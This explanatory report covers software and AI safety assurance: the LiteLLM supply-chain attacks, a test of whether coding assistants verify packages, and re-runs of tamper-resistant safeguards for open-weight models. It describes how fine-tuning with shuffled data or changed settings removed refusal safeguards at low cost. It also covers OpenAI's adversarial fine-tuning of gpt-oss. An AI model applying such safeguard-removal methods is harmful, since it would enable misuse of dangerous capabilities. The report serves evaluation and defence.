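Attackers reached LiteLLM through a scanner it used for assurance. The scanner was itself a dependency, and it ran where it could reach the secret needed to publish packages. A project can reduce this risk by pinning the scanner's version and checksum, and by running it on a separate machine that holds no publishing credentials. Trusted Publishing also helps because it leaves no long-lived upload token to steal, although malware inside the publishing process could still use the temporary credential before it expires.

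LiteLLM and PyPI disagree on how long the malicious versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) say about 40 minutes in LiteLLM's own report, *Security Townhall Updates*. PyPI reports 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads.

PyPI's longer period fits the download count better. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or at most about 2,000 times a minute. At that rate, there would be only 80,000 installations of all versions in 40 minutes. Over PyPI's period, the count implies that 40% to 50% of installations fetched whatever version was newest. The rest were presumably safe because their users had specified an older version.

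A lock file would have protected anyone who created it before the attack. But a lock file created during those two and a half hours would have recorded the malicious file's checksum, so the malware would have passed every later check.

A missing attestation would not have warned LiteLLM's users in March, because the project adopted Trusted Publishing only after the attack and its normal releases had no attestations either.

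### LiteLLM in October: a malicious release with a valid signature

After the March attack, LiteLLM introduced a new release process with isolated environments and stricter controls. It also had an outside firm, Veria Labs, audit its proxy, the server program through which companies send requests to models. Together, the audit and reports from independent researchers led to fixes for at least one critical and two high-severity faults, but the next attacker did not need a fault in the proxy.

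Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's account:

1. In May, a file in a public repository exposed the master key to an internal platform for AI agents. Staff noticed the mistake, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation.
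3. With this token, the attacker ran programs inside LiteLLM's repositories that extracted more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to make the release process fetch its code from a malicious repository. The approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker switched them off with the owner's token.
5. On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

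Normally a release also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to release more often. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

*LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) also reports that the attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to push and approve the packages, but LiteLLM is the only source for the detailed sequence. The company has an interest in showing that it now understands the attack, though its account is unflattering.

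GitHub requires developers to log in with more than a password, and this rule counts towards OpenSSF's Baseline badge. It did not stop the attacker, because GitHub issues these tokens after login.

LiteLLM says that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Checking the signature would have correctly shown that the release came from LiteLLM's pipeline. An attestation that named only this pipeline would have looked normal too. It would have revealed the change only if it also named the repository the pipeline fetched the code from, and someone knew that this was the wrong one.

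Since November, LiteLLM has used keyless signing, in which the release process proves its identity to a signing service and receives a key that soon expires, so there is no stored key to steal. But an attacker who controls the release process can still obtain a valid signature, so this change alone would not have stopped the October attack.

### Comparing a package with its source

Anyone could find traces of the October attack by comparing the published files with the public code. Singh (2026) did this in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, written for SafeDep, which sells protection against malicious packages.

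PyPI offered version 1.107.0 as ready-made packages and as a source archive. The packages contained three extra files, two of which Python loaded every time it started, even to run programs that never used LiteLLM. The source archive did not include these files, and its only suspicious line told the build tool to copy a folder called "cook" into the packages. No public version of LiteLLM's code contained that line or that folder.

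The repository's label for version 1.107.0 also pointed to code numbered 1.108.0. The archive more closely matched a later state of the code, apart from five edited files. One of these contained the suspicious line, and the other four contained a harmless edit that also appeared in LiteLLM's legitimate releases.

Those four harmless differences make the comparison hard to automate. A program that rejected every mismatch would have blocked the malicious release, but it would also have blocked ordinary LiteLLM releases, and users would soon have switched it off. A project has to make its normal releases match their source before a mismatch can signal possible tampering. Reproducible builds extend this matching to the finished package, where the three extra files were.

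*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog about the March attack, had already advised users to compare released files with the source. Its author maintains a rival to LiteLLM, but the advice is sound because the malicious code in all these attacks was missing from the public source. A careful comparison could have exposed even the versions with a valid attestation or signature.

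The comparison would not help if an attacker got malicious code into the source. Reviewers can miss such code, especially in files that are hard to read. PyPI advises projects not to accept such files from contributors and cites the attack on xz-utils, a compression program, in which the attacker hid code in a binary archive.

Outsiders also need the source code when a package is released. LiteLLM now sends fixes for its most severe vulnerabilities to a private registry before it publishes them. This gives its customers time to update before attackers can study the fix, but in the meantime nobody can compare those packages with public code.

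### What a compliance certificate covers

Software companies often show customers a certificate or report about the company's security as a whole. The most common are ISO/IEC 27001 certification, based on an international standard for managing information security, and a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

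The examiner might ask who may approve a release, read the written rule and check a sample of past approvals. These checks provide outside evidence about how the company works and can show that it ignores its own rules. But the examiner does not normally rebuild a package or compare it with its source, so neither document supports a claim that a particular release is free of malware.

The October attack began with the kind of failure such an examination looks for. LiteLLM staff identified an exposed key but failed to revoke it. An examiner could still easily miss one lapse. If a company has to revoke 200 keys in a year and forgets one, an examiner who checks 25 of the 200 at random has a 12.5% chance of picking the forgotten one.

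An examination of last year's records could not have covered the approval rule that LiteLLM relaxed in the week of the attack. A customer who receives such a document should therefore ask which systems and dates it covers, who did the work, and whether it included the release process.

### Does anyone check?

Signatures and attestations can protect users only if a person or program checks them before installation. None of the 25 AI projects in the Ada Logics audit checked them for the data they downloaded. AI coding assistants increasingly install the software. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) tested whether assistants look at such evidence.

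Shan made nine versions of each of six open-source research projects. One was unchanged. Others added a signed release, an attestation, a list of components or a statement of the project's official channels, and one added all four. In two versions, the signature or attestation came from the wrong identity, as it might after a hijacking. The last version contained contradictory information about the project.

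In each trial, an assistant received one version in an isolated container and had to install it. Shan judged the assistants by the container's record of opened files and executed commands, and ignored their own accounts. She had registered the plan before the first trial.

| Model | Trials | Opened the evidence before deciding | Ran a verification command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
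| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 360 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 1,920 | 9 | 0 |

The overall rate of 0.5% depends heavily on the choice of models. Qwen, a small model that Shan ran on her own computer, accounted for almost two thirds of the trials and usually finished in two steps, so it hardly looked at the projects. Sonnet opened the evidence in nine of its trials (2.5%). It then installed the software in six of them, and the other three sessions ended before it had installed it.

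The more important result, in the last column, is that no assistant ran a check, so none could discover that a signature came from the wrong identity. In a further 194 trials with three more capable models, including Claude Fable 5, the evidence was opened once and again no checks were run. Fable cost about a dollar per trial, ten times as much as Sonnet, and opened nothing in 50 trials, although 50 trials are too few to rule out a true rate of up to 7%.

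Half of the main trials required approval before each command. A script granted all 4,498 requests, and the approval requirement did not make the assistants more careful. This is weak evidence about human approval, since a person might have refused or asked where the software came from.

The setting also gave the assistants less reason to check than they would have had on PyPI. They had no internet access and installed from a folder they had been given, and most installations failed because other software was unavailable. The signing key was in the same folder as the signed file, so even a successful check would have proved little, because an attacker could have replaced both. Shan used one fixed prompt for each way of running the assistants, so the results don't show what they would do if a user told them to verify the software first.

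Shan concludes that the program that runs the assistant, not the model, should do the checking before every installation. This seems right, because checking a signature only requires following a fixed rule. She has not yet tested such a program. It could have rejected the second round of Ultralytics packages for their missing attestations, but it would have accepted the first round. It would also have accepted the October release of LiteLLM if it checked only the signature.

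PyPI also recommends that users set their installer to ignore any package less than, say, three days old. This precaution doesn't require anyone to read an attestation. A three-day wait would have kept out the first malicious Ultralytics version, which was available for about 12 hours, as well as the March versions of LiteLLM (two and a half hours) and the October version on PyPI (less than two hours).

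Waiting to install a new release helps only if someone else finds the malware in the meantime. In March, PyPI received the first report after 79 minutes, and a total of 13 users reported the packages. If everyone waited, PyPI would depend more on researchers who scan new packages without installing them for actual use. Waiting also delays urgent fixes, so Dependabot and Renovate, a similar program, skip the delay for security fixes by default.

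## Tamper-resistant models: outsiders re-run published safety tests

A valid signature cannot stop the person who downloads a model file from changing it, usually by fine-tuning, or training the model further on new examples. A little fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Since 2024, several research groups have claimed that they can train open-weight models to keep their safeguards despite such fine-tuning.

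### Why the claim matters once weights are public

A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and answers, watch for suspicious users and close their accounts. As *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains, these controls do not work for open-weight models, because users run the model themselves. Any lasting safeguard has to be in the weights. The developer also cannot recall downloaded copies, so a safeguard has to withstand attacks devised after release.

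If a safeguard survived fine-tuning, a developer could release a model that helps biology students but not someone who wants to build a biological weapon. A mistaken claim that a safeguard survives fine-tuning could be worse than no claim, because a developer might rely on it and release a model it would otherwise have kept private. In July 2025, the researchers who built the toolkit found no sign in public documents that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested what their models could do without safeguards. OpenAI has since had outsiders review such tests for its gpt-oss models.

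### The claim of August 2024

The best-known early claim comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their method, TAR, trains a model against simulated attacks:

1. The researchers scramble the model's internal response to text about a dangerous subject.
2. They simulate an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps. In each step, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to fit a small batch of examples.
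3. They adjust the original weights so that the attacked copy would be less useful to the attacker, while preserving the model's other abilities.
4. They repeat the simulation and adjustment 750 times, with varied attacks.

The training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

λ₁ × (attacker's success after a simulated attack) + λ₂ × (loss of ordinary ability)

The two weights, λ₁ and λ₂, set how much ordinary ability the researchers will give up for more resistance. For biology, they used λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 1.

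To measure dangerous knowledge, they used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of 25%. The questions are a stand-in and do not ask for weapon designs. The revised version of the paper gives these scores for biology:

| Model | Dangerous subject, before attacks | Dangerous subject, average after attacks | General knowledge, before attacks |
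|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| LLMU, an earlier method | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

After attacks, the score stayed much closer to random guessing with TAR than with earlier methods, but TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 13 points. The first version of the paper made a stronger claim, that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, based on tests with 28 attacks.

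### The same attack with the examples in another order

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google used the published models, code and data to re-run the tests of TAR and another safeguard, RepNoise. The developers of RepNoise had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

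The RepNoise code always presented the training examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues ran it unchanged, they got the reported results. They then ran each attack five times, shuffling the examples with a different random seed each time. In two of the three main settings, the most successful of the five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

TAR had the same weakness. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of their attacks failed completely and that a third raised the biology score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, and the best run of each reached more than 60%. The original scores fell within the range of the new runs, so they were genuine, but they understated what an attacker could achieve.

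An attacker needs only one successful run. Suppose an attack works with one in five orderings of the training examples. A researcher who tries one ordering has an 80% chance of seeing the safeguard hold, while an attacker who tries ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of breaking it at least once.

Other small changes did more damage. Both safeguards failed more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the original training program with a widely used one. A minor change of settings made a previously unreliable attack on TAR succeed consistently. The first published TAR model scored above 45% without any fine-tuning when the researchers reformatted the questions. Fine-tuning on supposedly harmless material also restored much of the score. The safeguard had therefore made the knowledge harder to reach without removing it.

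They also found drawbacks that the original tests had missed. The newer of two TAR models scored 4.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model. It also often gave garbled answers, even to simple biology questions.

Part of the problem was averaging the results across attacks. Of the 28 original attacks, 20 were variations of one approach on one dataset. Only two used a type of fine-tuning that both teams found effective against TAR. If those two attacks restored a score of 70% and the other 26 left it at 25%, the average would be 28%, close to guessing, even though an attacker would use one of the two that worked.

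### How the original researchers replied

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted the main findings and traced two of them to their own errors. The data meant to preserve the model's harmless abilities had contained a lot of text on the dangerous subject. They cleaned the data and trained new models, which no longer revealed more about that subject when the question format changed. Qi and colleagues confirmed this.

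The other error explains why the first test results looked so good. A standard software component had replaced the researchers' chosen random seeds with a default one, so every order of examples in the tests had already occurred in training. The safeguard had, in effect, been fitted to the tests, much as the matrix kernels in the GPU competition had been fitted to the organisers' test cases.

After correcting this, Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR held up consistently for 500 steps but that results varied at 1,000 steps. In the revised paper, they claim resistance to "hundreds of steps", average each attack over three seeds, and acknowledge that attackers can eventually get around such safeguards.

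The attacks Qi and colleagues re-ran lasted 1,000 steps, so they do not directly contradict the claim about 500 steps. But that narrower claim is much less useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because an attacker who can run 500 steps can usually run 1,000.

### Three things called reproducibility

The dispute involved three different properties, and people call all of them reproducibility.

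| Property | What the tester does | Result for the 2024 safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | Runs the same code on the same data with the same random choices | The reported RepNoise scores came out again |
| Same finding | Repeats the experiment with new random choices | Some runs broke both safeguards |
| Finding survives changed conditions | Uses different software, settings, data or question formats | Several changes broke the safeguards more reliably |

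A reproducible build has only the "same number" property, which is enough to show where a file came from.

A claim that a safeguard resists attackers has to hold when conditions change, because the attacker chooses the conditions. No researcher can test every change, so researchers also have to state which changes the claim covers. Qi and colleagues compare this to safe ratings. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim for a model could specify how many fine-tuning steps the attacker can run, what data they have and how many attempts they can make.

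Fine-tuning for harmless purposes can also weaken safeguards, and a developer might claim only that ordinary users won't weaken them by accident. The finding would then have to hold for the data and settings those users typically choose, but not for those a determined attacker would look for.

Reproducing the original result is still a useful first step, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether a different result comes from the new conditions or from a mistake in their copy of the experiment. Qi and colleagues first matched the published RepNoise scores with shuffling off, so they could attribute the failures to the order of the examples.

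### From suppressing knowledge to leaving it out

TAR is meant to suppress knowledge that a finished model has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the model from learning it. Before training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, they removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. These made up about 8% of the documents in the main training phase.

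The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text on the removed subject, more than ten times as much as the earlier safeguards in the comparison withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

A program that always picks the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions, so a model could score well without any knowledge of biology. The researchers therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test that never presented the options side by side.

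A filtered model could still answer questions about the dangerous subject if the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that tests like theirs can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as what they found.

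An attack of ten thousand steps is also inexpensive. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate from the reported computing time that one such attack takes about ten hours on a single high-end processor, or $50 at current prices. They estimate that reversing the safeguard costs less than $100 for someone who already has suitable data.

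That condition may matter more than the computing time. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material may be harder to collect. They did not measure how much data an attacker would need or how good it would have to be. The number of steps is easy to report, but it doesn't account for the data, which may be the attacker's largest expense.

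Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering, but on models of proteins instead of language. Some of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, as did several of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and left viral proteins out of the training data. The larger models became clearly worse at tasks involving viral proteins and stayed about as good at others, so the finding that filtering removes a chosen ability also held for protein models. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance. The cost of doing so rose with model size but was only $47 to $79 for the largest model.

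### What broader tests found in 2026

Researchers had tested most safeguards with different attacks and measures, so their results were hard to compare. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call this "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation". They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models and tried up to 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. They scored from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly the models complied with harmful requests, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test.

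For every model, at least one attack pushed the harm score above 0.74. Five of the models had special safeguards, including one trained with TAR. The TAR model's highest harm score was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's. Before any attack, however, it scored about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the unprotected model, partly because it didn't follow the required answer format.

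These results concern refusals rather than missing knowledge, so they don't show whether filtering works. The safeguards may still help against weaker attacks. One of them, Booster, cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attack lasted at most 64 steps and only 2% of its examples were harmful, but it failed against the full-strength attack.

Results also depend on when the model is tested. TAR looked stable at 500 steps but unreliable at 1,000. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, therefore tracks a model's safety and abilities throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after.

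The newest claim is for a method that combines filtering with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. For their largest model, with about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's predictions, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone.

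Glarou and Jaggi averaged over three seeds and let the attacker use the settings that worked fastest, avoiding two of the weaknesses in the first TAR tests. But 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the text used to train the model. On medical questions, the advantage over a finer form of filtering also disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

It would also be wrong to multiply the factor of 20 by the 300 million tokens from *Deep Ignorance*. *Deep Ignorance* measured answers to questions, whereas *DETER* measured how well a much smaller model predicted medical text. In *DETER*, filtering alone failed after 0.10 million tokens. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the claim that changes to the original training can make a safeguard harder to undo, but not the claim that a safeguard will stop an attacker who has suitable data and a modest budget.

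### What a margin of error covers

Many safety claims are simple percentages. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, give the example of a model that refuses 94% of harmful prompts. Suppose the test used 400 prompts, so the model refused 376 and complied with 24. If the prompts are a random sample, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

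1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 400) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

The refusal rate for prompts of this kind is therefore plausibly between 91.7% and 96.3%. This puts the failure rate between 3.7% and 8.3%, a range whose upper end is more than twice its lower end. A competing model that scores 95% on a similar test is not clearly safer. The tester would need about 2,170 prompts to reduce the margin of error to one percentage point.

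The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 400 prompts were 40 requests worded in ten ways each, and the model always treated all ten wordings alike, the test would have only 40 independent results. The margin would then be about 7.4 points.

Even a correct margin of error covers only chance in which prompts the tester drew, not errors in grading. If the grading program mistook a quarter of the harmful answers for refusals, there would really be 32 failures instead of the recorded 24, and the refusal rate would be 92% before accounting for sampling error.

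The margin of error also doesn't account for a different kind of attacker. Suppose an attacker can reword a refused request, and each wording has an independent 6% chance of success. After ten wordings, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46%. If the attacker fine-tunes the model first, the 94% refusal rate was measured on a different model from the one being attacked. Testing 40,000 prompts instead of 400 would shrink the margin to 0.23 percentage points but wouldn't fix either problem.

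### Are the weightiest claims the least reproducible?

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that AI research has its standards of evidence backwards, a pattern they call an "evidential inversion". Researchers who claim a better score at recognising images usually publish the code, the model and the test set. When a company claims that its model refuses harmful requests, readers often get only a percentage. When it claims that experts found the model gave no significant help with weapons, readers may get a paragraph with no test procedure. Yet governments and companies rely on these safety claims to decide whether a model is safe to release.

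As evidence, they cite a 2025 index that gave major AI developers an average transparency score of 40 out of 100. They did not try to reproduce a sample of published claims, so their evidence for the pattern is limited to such indexes, examples and their own ranking of types of claim. TAR is a partial exception because its claim was important and outsiders could test it using the public model and code.

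Their remedy is a rule for NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Authors would list every claim that an advanced model is safe enough, state exactly what they tested and report the uncertainty of each number. They would also assign each claim to one of three tiers:

| Tier | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Prompts, code, grading rules and model version, so that anyone can repeat the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
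| Controlled | Private access for a confidential panel or approved auditors, and a public summary | Strong conclusions with stated qualifications |
| Restricted | Only the claim and the reasons why even confidential review is impossible | Background information, but not a conclusion that a model is safe to release |

The controlled tier is their answer to the objection that some tests are too dangerous to publish. Prompts that reveal a model's knowledge of weapons could help an attacker, but a few trusted experts could still examine them, as ethics boards examine private patient records. Under the harsher restricted tier, a company could not use extremely sensitive evidence to support its main conclusion, even if the evidence were sound. This loss seems acceptable, since readers cannot tell such evidence from a bare assertion.

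Critics could also doubt that a confidential panel would stay independent. Few people have the necessary expertise, and many of them have worked with the companies they would review. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude anyone who had collaborated with a paper's authors in the past five years, and would log who opened which files. The exclusion would shrink the pool of reviewers further, and the proposed trial would handle at most five papers a year.

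Companies could avoid the rule by publishing safety claims on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the credibility of peer review. That may be true of research papers, but the researchers' main example of missing evidence is the set of reports Anthropic published in April 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview, and a conference has no power over those.

Another objection is that even a perfectly repeatable test can fail to predict what happens in real use. The proposal would require authors to state which version and setting they tested. This would help readers see how the test differs from real use, but it would not make the test a better predictor.

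Disclosure also doesn't guarantee that anyone will check. The first TAR paper, which came with a public model and code, might well have earned the proposed label "Publicly Reproducible", even though its tests presented examples in orders already used in training. The Association for Computing Machinery, whose badges inspired the proposal, distinguishes between available materials, reviewed materials and validated results. If labels for safety claims made a similar distinction, readers would know whether outsiders had repeated a test or only had the means to do so.

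## gpt-oss: outside reviewers of a developer's own risk tests

Before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible and measured the result. Outside experts reviewed the method, and one group also ran its own tests. But OpenAI decided what kinds of advice the reviewers could give, and it never told METR, one of the reviewers, which scores would have counted as too dangerous.

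### What OpenAI claimed

The two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, have about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes their training, test results and limits. Its main safety claim is that gpt-oss-120b "did not reach High capability" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after OpenAI fine-tuned the model with its best methods. High is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks.

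| Part of the claim | What OpenAI specified |
|---|---|
| Version | gpt-oss-120b, including copies fine-tuned by an attacker |
| Conditions of use | The highest reasoning setting, with tools such as a web browser |
| Harm | A significant increase in existing risks of severe harm; in biology, help that enables novices to create a known threat |
| Threat model | A skilled team with its own data and millions of dollars of computing, but unable to train such a model from scratch |
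| Threshold | "High", with no published scores that define it |

OpenAI also claimed that the unmodified model was below High in both areas and in AI self-improvement, and that releasing it would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

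1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, while its general abilities held up.
2. They trained a biology version to search the web and answer specialist questions, with extra practice at finding errors in laboratory procedures.
3. They trained a cybersecurity version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text.
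4. They compared the results with human experts where they could, with other open-weight models, and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High.

The model card reports how the biology scores compared with human ones:

| Biology test | Human score | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 63% (80th percentile of experts) | Above |
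| The same test | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Below |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 42% (median expert) | Below |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile of experts) | Below |

The claim about biology therefore depends heavily on the model's weakness at finding errors in lab procedures. Different tests, or a comparison with different experts, could have made the model look more dangerous.

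The fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level cybersecurity challenges. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks, even with hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as giving up too soon, which more cybersecurity training did little to fix.

To judge what the release would add, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open models that people could already download, starting with DeepSeek's R1-0528. Two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out partway through the work, and OpenAI concluded that these had caught up with gpt-oss on biology. Wallace and colleagues are less categorical. They found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models and might add a small amount of new biological risk. They didn't fine-tune the other models in the same way, so the comparison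 probably understates what an attacker could already do with them.

### What the reviewers saw and recommended

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: METR, a group that evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks; and Daniel Kang, a researcher who studies how AI agents exploit software vulnerabilities. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and methods, and had one hour to question the researchers.

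According to METR (2025), the early results came from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments afterwards, taking the reviewers' advice into account. This timing gave the reviewers a chance to improve the tests, but they gave their advice before most of the evidence for the claim existed. METR later read the published paper to see what OpenAI had changed.

OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and would improve the tests or add new ones. Each also had to take no more than 14 working days and use data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. The threat model excluded some plausible routes to harm. For example, a biology company with a larger budget might retrain the model for legitimate research and publish the new weights, which someone else could misuse.

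The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked urgent. The table shows some of the main ones.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check the test on published lab procedures more thoroughly | Corrected the test and added a similar one with unpublished procedures |
| Train the model on material closer to that test | Added such material |
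| Separate refusals from failures of ability | Reported them separately |
| State what resources the attacker has | Added a description |
| Give clear criteria for a rating of High | Explained the choice of tests but published no thresholds |
| Let the model make several attempts and use the best one, in all tests | Declined, because it expected little gain |
| Drop the published-procedures test from the criteria | Declined, because this would leave a major gap |
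| Measure how far open models could help where closed ones refuse | Declined, because closed models rarely refused the test questions |

The review improved the evidence. METR had focused on the published-procedures test because o3 had already beaten the experts on OpenAI's three other biology tests. A fault in that one test could have changed the conclusion. The added test gave OpenAI a second measure of the same weakness, using material the model could not have seen online.

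The published counts are slightly inconsistent. METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, which leaves five for the other reviewers. But OpenAI counts 12 recommendations as urgent, and METR marked only six of its own that way, so the other reviewers would have had to make six urgent ones. OpenAI may have counted or labelled some recommendations differently, but outsiders can't tell without the full list. The card explains why OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations but not why it declined the other eight. METR received reasons for those of its own recommendations that OpenAI had not adopted.

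### Thresholds that METR could not see

METR's main remaining concern was how OpenAI decides that a model has reached High. OpenAI first said that it considers test results, threat models and safeguards in a "holistic process". When METR raised the issue again, the company replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds written down in advance. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

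Without the thresholds, METR could judge whether a test was well designed but not whether OpenAI had drawn the right conclusion from the score. It also could not rule out that the company had adjusted its thresholds after seeing the results. METR would like developers to publish thresholds and keep them fixed from one release to the next. As a compromise, a developer that needs to update its tests could give outside reviewers the new thresholds before running the tests.

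Even the human scores are hard to interpret. For the published-procedures test, OpenAI's card describes 54% as the experts' consensus score, while Wallace and colleagues describe it as the 80th percentile of individual experts, which is a different standard. OpenAI says it implemented a recommendation to report expert scores more clearly.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its summary. OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the early draft and the published paper, because the company treats drafts as confidential. METR removed the reference and disclosed the removal. METR says its conclusions did not change, but readers can't use the removed comparison to judge how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria.

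### Reviewing a method, repeating a test, designing a new one

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, distinguishes several kinds of outside assessment. These distinctions help clarify what the gpt-oss reviewers did.

| Kind of assessment | What the assessor does | Use for gpt-oss before release |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology review | Examines whether the tests measure what they are supposed to | METR, SecureBio and Kang |
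| Replication | Runs the developer's tests again | None reported |
| Holistic review | Examines the reasoning from the results to the decision | OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group only |
| Robustness assessment | Tests the model with the assessor's own methods | SecureBio |

The Forum also describes supplementation, in which outsiders provide expertise or staff for the developer's own assessment. This helps the developer but is not an independent check of its claims.

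A methodology review can reveal that a biology test measures textbook knowledge instead of practical skill, but according to the Forum, it can't catch mistakes that occur while the test runs. In the tamper-resistance research, a software component replaced the chosen random seeds with a default one. A reviewer who read only the description of that experiment would probably have approved it.

Replication could catch such a mistake, and the Forum advises concentrating it on results that are surprising or close to a threshold. For gpt-oss, that would mean the two tests on lab procedures. But replication can't replace a review of the method, because rerunning a test that measures the wrong thing produces the same wrong answer.

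SecureBio used its own tests, which could reveal abilities that OpenAI had not thought to look for. On four automated tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528. OpenAI's model card also covers longer tasks and manual attempts to obtain harmful answers, and it describes the fine-tuned model as less reliable and thorough than o3. Both summaries may be right, but they give different impressions of how close the models were.

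### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to show how much trust an audit's conclusion requires.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditors take on trust | What they still can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, and some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out, and practices that differ from the documents |
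| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer; part of the model's internals, versions without safeguards, decision records and staff interviews | That the areas they sampled are typical and the company is not deceiving them | Problems in other areas, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, training data, records and staff | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring or hardware |
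| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

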